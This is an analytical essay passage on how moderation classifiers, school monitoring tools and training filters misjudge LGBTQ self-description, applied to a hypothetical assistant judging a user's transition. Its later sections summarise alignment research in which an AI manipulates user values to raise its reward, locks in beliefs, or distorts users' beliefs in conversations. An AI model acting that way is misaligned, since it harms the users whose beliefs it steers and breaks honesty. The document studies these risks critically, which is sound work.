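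The longer prompt added definitions and also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had assumed. The basic prompt did not mention the author. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking the models the same question as the annotators. A third prompt, with the assumption but no definitions, would have separated the two effects.

Chance and Chang also examined the models' explanations. When the prompt included definitions, words from it such as "pride" and "camaraderie" became prominent in explanations of why a post was reclaimed. "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory. Remarks on features of the post itself, such as a playful tone, became rarer. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models repeated the definitions to justify either answer.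 But people who apply a rule also tend to quote it whichever way they decide, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. The vocabulary is therefore weak evidence about how the models reached their decisions.

Chance and Chang tested one set of definitions and no worked examples, so their experiment does not establish the broader claim that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the judgement needed for reclaimed language. In the QueerReclaimLex study, worked examples had helped LLaMA 2 but made Mistral too lenient. Both studies support the claim that an instruction to be lenient can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If designers told Nora's assistant that coming out is no sign of corruption, they would have to check that it could still recognise a user who was being manipulated.

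### Whether newer models would do better

The language models in these audits date from early 2025 or before, and newer generations have since replaced them. The commercial services also change, often without public notice. The error rates above are therefore not estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

More capable models could plausibly avoid some of these errors. The text alone shows that a neutral sentence about gay people, or an objection to someone else's insult, is harmless. The large gap between AutoMod and the seven language models suggests that better reading of the whole message helps. A stronger model might also notice that a British writer means cigarettes by "fags", or that "some of us" places the writer inside the group.

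Other errors come from missing information. The right verdict can depend on who wrote the text, as it did for most examples in QueerReclaimLex. If the text doesn't reveal this, even a more capable model could at best flag the case as uncertain.

Chance and Chang recommend that platforms send posts to human reviewers when the meaning depends on who is speaking, and that the affected communities help write the policies. Human review would help only if the reviewers had more information than the model. Even *IYKYK*'s annotators disagreed about isolated posts, so a reviewer would need at least the surrounding conversation, and sometimes the writer's account of what the word meant.

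## Coming-out posts and self-description on platforms and in school monitoring

A coming-out post often contains neither a slur nor a joking insult, so it should be easier to judge than drag queens' banter. There is little direct evidence on how classifiers score such posts. The closest tests used short invented sentences, and words like "gay" raised the scores from Perspective in 2017 and from all five commercial services audited in 2024.

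Real posts are longer and more varied. Someone who comes out to friends may also mention years of fear, a row with parents, surgery or thoughts of suicide. Any of these could raise the score further, while affectionate words could lower it. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing coming-out posts with other personal announcements of similar length and tone, such as news of a divorce or a religious conversion. Most evidence about actual posts comes from users who report that a platform removed theirs.

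### Removals that trans users report

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed US adults in two stages. They first asked 909 people whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content or account "for reasons you disagreed with". They recruited extra trans, LGBTQ, non-white and conservative respondents, so the overall rates do not describe the American public, but comparisons between groups are still informative.

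Among trans respondents, 46% reported a removed post and 19% a removed account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender (non-trans) respondents. After adjustment for politics, race, age and other factors, being trans multiplied the odds of a removed post by 3.2 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.1). Being lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer multiplied them by only 1.2, with an interval of 0.8 to 1.7, which is compatible with no difference. If high toxicity scores for words like "gay" had caused most of the removals, the odds for lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer respondents should have been higher.

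The second survey asked people who had lost a post or an account to describe what happened. The team analysed answers from 207 trans, Black and conservative respondents, 66 of whom were trans. One person's answers could fit several categories.

| What trans respondents said a site had removed | Number, of 66 |
|---|---|
| Political content | 15 |
| Content removed as "adult" although it followed the rules | 14 |
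| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 10 |
| Queer content | 6 |
| Content about being trans | 3 |
| Content about trans surgery | 3 |
| A slur the writer used of themselves | 1 |

Political posts were about as common among the conservative and Black respondents. The "adult" removals were much more typical of trans respondents and often involved pictures. One person had posted a selfie on Tumblr with tape covering their chest, and another had linked to an educational blog about surgery. A text-only toxicity classifier cannot explain those cases. Another respondent had pictures of pet cats removed, so some of the errors probably had nothing to do with identity. Reclaimed slurs, which dominate the research on classifiers, came up only once among the 66.

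One respondent said that he came out as transgender on Facebook and the post disappeared within an hour. Another wrote that Tumblr had removed a post about being gay on the grounds that it was adult content. Neither account shows how the site made its decision. A classifier may have flagged the posts, or a hostile acquaintance may have reported them and a hurried moderator agreed. Of the 200 respondents who had lost content, 68% believed that the platform itself had removed it, but "the platform" could mean a program or an employee.

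Haimson and colleagues could not check any of these reports against the platforms' records, and their survey counted only removals that the respondent disagreed with. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) write in *(In)visible moderation* that bias is hard to assess because the processes behind removals are largely invisible. Trans people may have lost more posts because they posted more, hostile users reported them more often, or the filters were biased.

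Haimson and colleagues also had to judge which removed posts had followed the rules. They compared respondents' descriptions with the sites' policies, and respondents may have described their own posts favourably. The researchers state that they are all politically liberal and that they chose to centre the concerns of oppressed groups. They discuss a trans user's "fuck off" to someone the user considered transphobic as part of a moderation grey area, but another team might have called it a plain breach. Their explanation for the difference in how often people reported removals depends partly on this coding, though the difference itself does not.

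Two trans respondents had trouble with "real name" rules. One tried to open a Facebook account under a chosen name, and Facebook deleted it immediately because the respondent had no valid identification in that name. Facebook gave an older record more weight than the person's own statement of who they were, as Nora's assistant might. Such rules also stop impostors, but they work against people whose documents don't yet show the name they use.

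### Five reviews of one Instagram post

The record is much clearer for a case that reached the Oversight Board, which can overturn moderation decisions by Meta, Instagram's owner. The Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an account devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture. In November 2021 the user posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, said the user had been abused with one of the words, did not condone their use and wanted to reclaim their power.

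| Stage | What prompted the review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First moderator | Report for adult nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| Second moderator | Report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| Third moderator | User's appeal | Restored |
| Fourth moderator | Report for hate speech | Removed again |
| Fifth moderator | User's second appeal | Removal upheld |
| Internal team at Meta | Referral from an employee | Restored |

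The user had appealed to the Board before the internal team restored the post. The Board took the case anyway to examine the error, and in June 2022 it overturned Meta's original decision.

Users' reports and appeals prompted all five ordinary reviews, and the Board does not attribute any of the removals to a classifier. The moderators were fluent Arabic speakers. Meta's policy allowed slurs "used self-referentially or in an empowering way", and the caption stated the writer's purpose. Three of the five reviews still found a violation, so reviewers can misjudge a post even when the writer has explained the use of a word. Meta said the removals were based on pictures of two of the words, so these moderators seem to have worked much like a keyword filter.

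The moderators' reasons for doing so are unknown because Meta did not require them to record any. Their guidance was in English, and the Board recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects they used. The Board also noted that luck played a part, since Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in a form. This is less likely to happen for posts in languages and communities that few Meta employees follow.

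The user told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-reported the account's posts. Repeated reports can turn a modest error rate into a likely removal. Suppose that a moderator wrongly removes a harmless post 20% of the time and that each review is independent. After five reports, the chance of at least one removal is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the writer appeals every removal and the second moderator is equally reliable, a removal stands only when both moderators are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The probability that five reports lead to a lasting removal is then 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Appeals help a good deal in this invented case. They help less if moderators share a misunderstanding, as they may when they work from the same guidance.

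The decision describes Meta's rules and staff in 2021 and 2022, and one case is not enough to estimate an error rate. The case does show that replacing a classifier with people would not by itself have kept this post up.

### School software that treated "gay" as a warning

Student-monitoring software scans pupils' writing for signs that they are in danger or might harm someone, and alerts adults who have authority over them. A pupil's self-description can therefore have serious consequences even if nobody deletes it.

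*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell online monitoring to schools. Twelve said they monitor pupils around the clock, in and out of school. Ten said they use AI to flag activity, but only six described a team of people who review the flags. Two offered a crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. These figures come from the companies' own descriptions, not from tests of their products. The findings suggest that pupils whose only device comes from the school are monitored the most.

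Gaggle is one of the best-documented school monitoring products. According to *Beyond the Classroom*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, it scans emails, documents and images in pupils' school Google and Microsoft accounts. It can also do this when pupils log in on their own computers. An AI filter checks the material against a list of blocked words, and Gaggle's human reviewers can pass worrying items to the school.

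In 2022 LA School Report described the list as a dictionary of thousands of words that might indicate trouble, including references to violence, drugs and sex. The list also contained "gay" and "lesbian", which Gaggle defended as necessary. The apparent rationale has some basis. On a page for a recorded webinar, *Lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, and questioning (LGBTQ) youth are struggling*, Gaggle writes that the youth mental health crisis disproportionately affects LGBTQ pupils. If so, a pupil who writes "gay" may be more likely than average to need help.

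A word can be linked to higher risk and still be a poor basis for an alert. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 in every 1,000 documents come from a pupil in immediate danger, and that the rate is three times as high for documents containing "gay". Then 6 in 1,000 documents containing the word come from a pupil in danger, so an alert based on the word alone would be wrong 994 times in 1,000. Human reviewers would discard many of the false alerts, but only after a stranger had read what the pupil wrote.

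The 74, an education news site, analysed nearly 1,300 Gaggle alerts from schools in Minneapolis. Some concerned suicidal plans, eating disorders or abuse at home, but others concerned harmless classroom assignments, casual conversations and private journal entries. Towleroad, an LGBTQ news site, reports that three dozen of the records The 74 examined involved LGBTQ terms. If those records belong to the same set, they make up only about 3% of the alerts, though they would have concerned a small group of pupils.

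In the best-known false alarm, Gaggle flagged a class assignment by a Minneapolis pupil named Logsdon-Wallace about his suicide attempt and the role of music in his recovery. The alarm did not depend on an identity term. School officials contacted his mother. He told the Guardian that he had been trying to be open with his teacher, and that he felt betrayed because the alarm came when he was much better. The essay contained the word "suicide", and a cautious adult might reasonably have checked on him, but Gaggle flagged a danger he had come through as if it were still present.

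Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, denied that the software was biased. OutFront Magazine's *LGBTQ Students Reportedly Targeted by Surveillance Programs* quotes him as saying that the company does not "make a judgement on that level of the context". This partly answers the charge of prejudice, because matching words against a list does not require hostility to gay people. But it is a weak defence of the alerts, since telling a pupil in danger from one who mentions a girlfriend requires context.

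### Changes to the word lists

The criticism had some effect. The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, accepted $25,000 from Gaggle in 2022, then said it would return the money because of concerns about harm to LGBTQ pupils. Gaggle later announced that it would stop flagging words like "gay" and "lesbian". In *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns*, Downes quotes a news report that gives the stated reason as "greater acceptance of queer kids in schools". That reason concerns a change in schools rather than whether the words had been poor evidence of danger, so by the same reasoning Gaggle could restore them if acceptance fell.

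GoGuardian, a larger competitor, told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that it had removed LGBTQ terms too. EFF welcomed both changes in June 2023 but found that the tools still commonly flagged LGBTQ resources for words such as "sex" and "breasts". Perspective's errors had shifted similarly, from group names to the words around them.

A simple keyword matcher stops flagging a word once the word is deleted from its list. A trained model is harder to correct, because it could have learned from past alerts to associate "gay" with risk, and it would keep that association after the list changed. It is not known whether any vendor's model has done this. FOX 26's *Houston-area districts confirm A.I. monitoring tools on student devices* reports that in July 2025 a district near Houston considered a GoGuardian contract worth up to $1.6 million. It remained unclear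 which words could trigger an alert in the area's schools and how many alerts were false.

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, stopped using the student-monitoring software Gaggle in 2025, while students were suing over it (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*). The district still maintained in court that its use of Gaggle had been lawful and had kept students safe.

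### Outing and the case for saving lives

An alert from school monitoring software can out a pupil by revealing their sexuality or gender to their parents without their consent. Privacy International's *School monitoring software flags LGBTQ+ content as "pornographic"* reports that Minneapolis administrators notified parents that Gaggle had flagged their children's work for mentioning suicide, "gay" or "lesbian". EFF considers outing especially harmful when relatives or school staff do not support a queer identity.

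It is uncertain how often school monitoring software outs LGBTQ students. Jackson (2026) claims in a newsletter article, *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, that 29% to 30% of LGBTQ students in monitored schools reported that software had outed them, but he does not name the survey. The figure probably comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, whose question appears to have included students who knew of someone else's outing. If so, the figure greatly overstates how many students were outed themselves, because every classmate who knew of one student's outing could also answer yes.

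IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?* reports that school administrators and vendors argue monitoring has saved lives by detecting threats and mental health crises. This is plausible, since some of the Minneapolis alerts concerned suicidal plans. But a pupil who gets help after an alert might have got it anyway from a friend or a teacher. To estimate how many deaths the software prevents, researchers would have to compare similar schools with and without it, and they would need a great many because suicide is rare.

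O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the monitoring software works, and Jackson cites a 2023 RAND Corporation study that found only scant evidence that it prevents suicide. The software may still work, but schools have accepted a known risk to some LGBTQ pupils in return for a benefit that nobody has measured well. Removing identity terms from the lists would probably lose little of that benefit, because a pupil who plans suicide and mentions being gay is likely to use other words that trigger an alert.

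### The cost to people who are exploring an identity

People who are unsure of their identity may need to try out a description before they settle on it. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference, where queer researchers discussed how moderation affects this process. The sixteen participants worked in groups of four. Each group examined one of four types of AI system and traced possible harms to stages of its development.

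The moderation group considered a model that removes sexually explicit images. Its members argued that removals break up the online spaces where queer people, especially young ones, explore their identity and find others like them. Those whose only community is online could become isolated. The group also thought creators learn to censor themselves when they cannot find out why a site removed something.

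These are informed opinions rather than measurements. The organisers' scenario already mentioned documented disparities affecting queer creators, and the worksheet asked for harms, so the group was unlikely to find none. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar findings. A stronger study would follow people who are questioning their identity and compare what they post and whom they talk to before and after a removal.

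The harm an error does probably depends on when it happens. A drag queen who loses a tweet still has friends who know what she meant and an audience for her next one, but a pupil who writes "I think I might be gay" once, in a document he believes is private, may never write it again after an alert. The man whose coming-out post was removed from Facebook told Haimson and colleagues that the removal reminded him that trans people have no place on social media. His reaction shows that a removal can discourage someone, but not how often this happens.

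The workshop group that considered mental health chatbots had many worries about them, but accepted that for queer people in unsupportive surroundings, the benefits of access might outweigh the harms. Whether they do depends partly on who else can read the conversation. In a 2026 press release, Gaggle described ReachOut AI, its new chatbot for pupils, as an anonymous space. Yet the sample reply addresses the pupil by her first name, and Gaggle's counsellors step in when a conversation suggests a safety concern. Gaggle does not explain in the release whether a question about being gay could count as a safety concern.

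## Toxicity filters and reward signals in the training of language models

A moderation filter normally affects only the people whose writing it screens. If developers also use the filter to train a language model, its errors can affect people the model later talks to or assesses. An assistant like Nora's would probably run on such a model.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers then train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They can use a toxicity classifier to remove text before pretraining, steer what the model writes, or grade its output. The preferences can also be biased. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the numbers below are not estimates for current assistants.

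### Text removed before training

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its developers removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "porn", "sex" and a slur for gay men. T5, a model whose vocabulary came from the filtered pages, could split "sex" into "s" and "ex".

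In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that kept the blocked pages. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, religion or infant care. The team then measured how strongly each of 22 kinds of identity mention was linked to removal, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

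PMI = log [P(removed | mention) / P(removed)]

A PMI of zero means that the blocklist was no more likely to remove pages with the mention than pages in general. "Lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual" had the highest values. Since "heterosexual" is among them, the blocklist seems to have caught pages that discuss sexuality of any kind. It probably still removed a larger share of pages about LGBTQ people, because a page about a husband and wife seldom calls them heterosexual.

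Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of removed pages, apparently 50 containing "lesbian" and 50 containing "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, so the blocklist's precision was about 78% for "lesbian" and 64% for "gay". Its false positive rate is unknown because nobody counted the harmless pages about gay people that stayed in. They did report that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These rates are approximate because a statistical model assigned each page's dialect from its wording.

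Later developers replaced word lists with trained classifiers. Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, was filtered with a classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) tested this classifier on 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles that contained queer slang and that they had judged harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.81% of them. HateBERT, a model tuned to detect implied hate, flagged 31.16%.

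Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with drag expressions, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone slyly), scored just as high. The 8% loss of such sentences was concentrated on certain words, so a corpus could lose much more than 8% of the friendly examples of a reclaimed slur.

The labels have limits because one researcher judged most of the sentences alone, although 33 volunteers checked 12% of the dataset and agreed moderately well about which sentences were harmful. The two percentages also don't show whether the classifiers misjudge queer slang more often than other slang.

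### Models steered by toxicity scores

Detoxification makes a language model write less toxic text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first continued the model's training on harmless comments. The second, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote. The third, GeDi, combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four depended on ratings from Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset.

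The team measured the side effects by perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens a probability of pᵢ, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Just over half of the search words for the second set were LGBTQ terms, such as "gay", "trans" and "queer". The others named groups such as Muslims and Mexicans, and the result combines all these groups. The second figure may also understate the damage, because Xu and colleagues first used Perspective to remove toxic tweets, which would also have removed harmless tweets that Perspective misjudged as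 toxic.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) applied Perspective at an earlier stage, using it to filter C4 before training models with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on what was left. The strictest filter kept only the 22% of documents that scored 0.05 or below. Perplexity rose by about 19% on the documents that Perspective rated least toxic and more than doubled on those it rated most toxic. (These figures are calculated from the published losses, which are logarithms of perplexity.) Human raters agreed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text.

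Welbl and colleagues found that prediction also worsened more on text about actresses than on text about actors, and more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans. They did not run this test on LGBTQ text, but they did measure how often the word "gay" appeared in what the models wrote. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the unfiltered model's contained "gay", compared with 30.2% after the strictest filtering.

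The share of flagged texts containing "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2% because the filtered model produced fewer flagged texts of other kinds. This does not mean that it wrote about gay people more often. If the number of flagged texts with "gay" had stayed the same, an 86% drop in all flagged texts would have been enough to cause the rise. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Developers who kept lowering the toxicity score might therefore have taught the model to avoid a topic without making it any less abusive.

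Filtering also made the model slightly less useful for recognising toxicity. A classifier built on the unfiltered model's internal states had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one built on the strictly filtered model. Welbl and colleagues argue that language models should not write reclaimed slurs, because they have no identity that would make such use safe. This is a reasonable rule for what a model writes, but a model that assesses people has to understand words it should never use, and a filter that removes those words also removes examples of both friendly and hostile use.

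### Scores learned from human preferences

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then adjust the reward model until the differences between its scores (r) predict those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. With either method, if the people who compare answers tend to mark down a dialect or an identity, the language model can learn to do the same.

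*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after using fixed rules to translate the texts into African American English. After translation, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

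All 17 models also scored the original answers above the translated ones. But speakers of the dialect had rated the translation rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may partly have been penalising odd English. On 2,365 texts that people had written or translated by hand, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The evidence is therefore stronger for the drop in accuracy than for a general bias against the dialect, although the drop was also measured on the rule-based translations.

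*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a simpler test for identity bias. The researchers place a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before the same answer and check whether the reward model's preferences change. Developers could run the test with "I am gay" or "I am a trans woman". The researchers acknowledge that people seldom write this way, but the test isolates the effect of the statement.

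Such results are hard to compare between models because each reward model has its own scale. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average bias about occupations of 26.975 points for one model and 0.002 for another, but these figures alone do not show that the first model is less fair. The paper's main warning is that a reward model that ranks higher on standard tests can still have more social bias.

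### Preference training and coming out

The most direct evidence on self-disclosure comes from Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*. They gave 16 models the start of a sentence to continue, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and". The 90,000 prompts combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of stating an identity. A classifier then labelled each continuation's attitude to the person as positive, neutral or negative.

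The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the continuations were negative for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones. The columns compare the pretrained model with versions trained further on example answers, on preferences (by DPO), or on both.

| Model | Pretrained only | Example answers | Preferences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
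| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The preference data were meant to make the models helpful and harmless. Training on preferences alone narrowed the gap in both Pythia models but more than doubled it in the larger Llama model. Ovalle and colleagues count the smaller Llama model's 0.2-point change as a third significant improvement, though it is well within the margin of error. Combining both kinds of training, the usual procedure, widened the gap in three models and left it unchanged in the fourth.

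If the classifier reacts to a word like "genderfluid", part of the gap is an artefact. This would not easily explain why the gap changed between versions of the same model, since they all received the same prompts. A negative label can also cover very different stories. In one example, a preference-trained model continued a sentence about "an out and proud bigender person" by describing her as living a lie and afraid that her bosses would fire her. Saying that she is living a lie demeans her, but her fear of being fired could come from a sympathetic account of discrimination.

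Ovalle and colleagues also examined the rewards implied by DPO, which they inferred from how much the training changed the probability of a text. They report that these rewards can reinforce stigma, and that the models' outputs can include the stereotype that gender-diverse people are mentally unstable. That stereotype would be especially harmful in an assistant deciding whether coming out was a sign of damage. In the team's survey of public documentation for 15 leading model families, only the documentation for the Claude models reported testing preferences for bias.

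### One tool as filter and yardstick

Researchers could miss such biases if they tested a model with the same tool used in its training. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective was often used for both. Of the papers they reviewed, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Another 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, 83 compared it with other systems, and the remaining 18 critiqued it.

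Filtering training data with Perspective can remove harmless sentences about gay people, and a model trained on the remaining data may write fewer such sentences. If researchers then grade that model with Perspective, it gets a better score for mentioning gay people less often.

Welbl and colleagues partly addressed this problem by filtering a model's outputs with a separate classifier, so that Perspective would not both filter and score them. But they had trained that classifier on Civil Comments too, so it could share some of Perspective's errors. They filtered the training text with Perspective itself, because it best matched the score they would use for evaluation. Their human raters found that, after strong detoxification, most of the texts with very high Perspective scores were not toxic. One text that scored 0.95 advertised lessons in the double bass and the bassoon.

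Relying on a closed tool also made rankings unstable. When other researchers rescored the outputs of 37 language models with a later version of Perspective, the models' order on a well-known toxicity benchmark changed. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or openly available classifiers with fixed versions. They acknowledge they have not measured how much the loop between filtering and grading amplified Perspective's errors. The same loop could form around any tool that replaces Perspective, including a language model that both labels training data and grades the models trained on it.

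### Whether later training corrects an early bias

Veloso and colleagues showed that further training can reduce bias. They continued pretraining OLMo, an open model with a billion parameters, on their harmless examples of queer slang. Its score on WinoQueer, a test of anti-LGBTQ stereotypes, improved for every group tested. As expected, the model also became better at predicting queer slang.

Their comparison of models trained on 25 different mixtures of text complicates the case against filters. Models that predicted queer slang better tended to have more stereotype bias, with a correlation of −0.34 between prediction error and bias. The confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.07, so there may be no real link. If there is one, a likely reason is that web text containing queer slang also contains much hostility. In that case, a filter could reduce both a model's stereotypes and its understanding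 of queer speech, and developers who dropped the filter would have to add friendly examples, as in the OLMo experiment.

Researchers cannot infer a finished assistant's bias from the filter its developers used, because later training stages can reduce that bias, as in OLMo, or increase it, as in most of the models that Ovalle and colleagues tested. To isolate the filter's effect, they would have to train two models that differed only in the filter, give both the same further training, and compare how they judged people who had come out. No published study appears to have done this.

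## Would an AI that judges changed values repeat the error?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a long-serving assistant would mistake coming out for manipulation, so any answer has to be inferred from the moderation cases, philosophical work on changing values, and one large study of a classifier that looks for distorted beliefs and values. A capable assistant would probably not react to the word "gay" as Perspective did in 2017. But it would compare the person with records from before they came out, and could reach a similar verdict that way.

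### Why designers might want corruption judgements

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that even an AI built to help people could corrupt their values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. Another of Dai's posts, quoted on the wiki page *Human safety problem*, compares a human being to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

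This comparison gives a reason to check people's values, but no way to tell which of two conflicting sets is damaged. Nora's judgement might fail after she comes out because the situation is unfamiliar. But it's equally possible that her earlier life as a man only shows how she behaved under a narrow range of conditions.

People also don't always notice when they have been misled. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or values. Among rated conversations, those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average. A system that treated approval as proof that a user had not been misled would miss these users.

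Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that the difficulty would remain even if designers knew everyone's preferences exactly. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state" θ at each step, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. A reward function R then scores each step as a person in a given state would. A designer who wants the AI to maximise the total has to choose whose scores to add up. Two obvious choices are the person at each moment and the person at the start:

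Real-time reward = Σ R(step t, scored in state θₜ)

Initial reward = Σ R(step t, scored in state θ₀)

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want this at first and scores the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure +100. The total is +100 after three exposures, so an AI that maximises real-time reward over more than two steps will convert him and keep him converted.

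Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts out sceptical. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it steers him back to believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment "reward lock-in". The table applies four of their objectives to Nora.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it could mean for Nora |
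|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The assistant helps her transition, but may steer her towards wishes that are easy to satisfy |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It keeps serving the man in its records and may try to bring him back |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every state she could reach, each of which must prefer the assistant to no assistant | It does little or nothing where her old and new wishes conflict |

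Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Their toy examples can show that an objective may fail, but not how often it would.

They also note that a different story can reverse people's intuitions about an example without changing its mathematics. If the unwanted material were trans people's accounts of their lives instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob avoided it because he was afraid of recognising himself, his scores could be exactly the same. A judge therefore cannot tell corruption from self-discovery by the pattern of preferences before and after a change, and needs to know how the change came about.

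### When a change counts as a person's own

Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on AI alignment, argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on the process, not the result, because a change in values also changes the standard by which the person would judge the result. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. In another, Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. For Ammann, the important difference is how much each of them directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

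A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate and offers the whole account as a starting point.

Nora might resemble Daniel if she had spent years reading and thinking about gender, or she might resemble Finley if the change began with recommended videos by trans women. Many real people's histories would include some of both, since people usually learn the words for an identity from someone else.

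The same test applies to Nora's earlier self-description. She may have called herself a man for decades because her family and schoolmates would have punished anything else. In that case she had less control over the old description than over the new one. An assistant that examined only how she now differs from its records would miss this.

Reversibility cannot be a strict requirement either. Some medical steps in a transition are permanent, but so is having a child, and few people would call parenthood corrupting for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* quotes Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who describes such personal transformations as "irrevocable".

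The philosopher Agnes Callard, on whom Ammann draws, explains how someone can work rationally towards values they do not yet hold. Daniel has what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a good he cannot yet fully appreciate. People in the middle of such a change may explain it badly. If the assistant expected Nora to give clear reasons in her first week, it could mistake vagueness that is normal so early for a sign that the idea was someone else's.

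L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. Philosophers have applied the idea to parenthood, gender transition and religious conversion. If Paul is right, nobody can know in advance what such a change will be like, so a lack of foresight is not evidence of manipulation. Her critics reply that testimony and imagination can teach people a good deal beforehand. Rachel McKinnon argues that transition can be a rational choice even for someone who does not know what it will be like, because the alternative may be severe depression and a risk of suicide.

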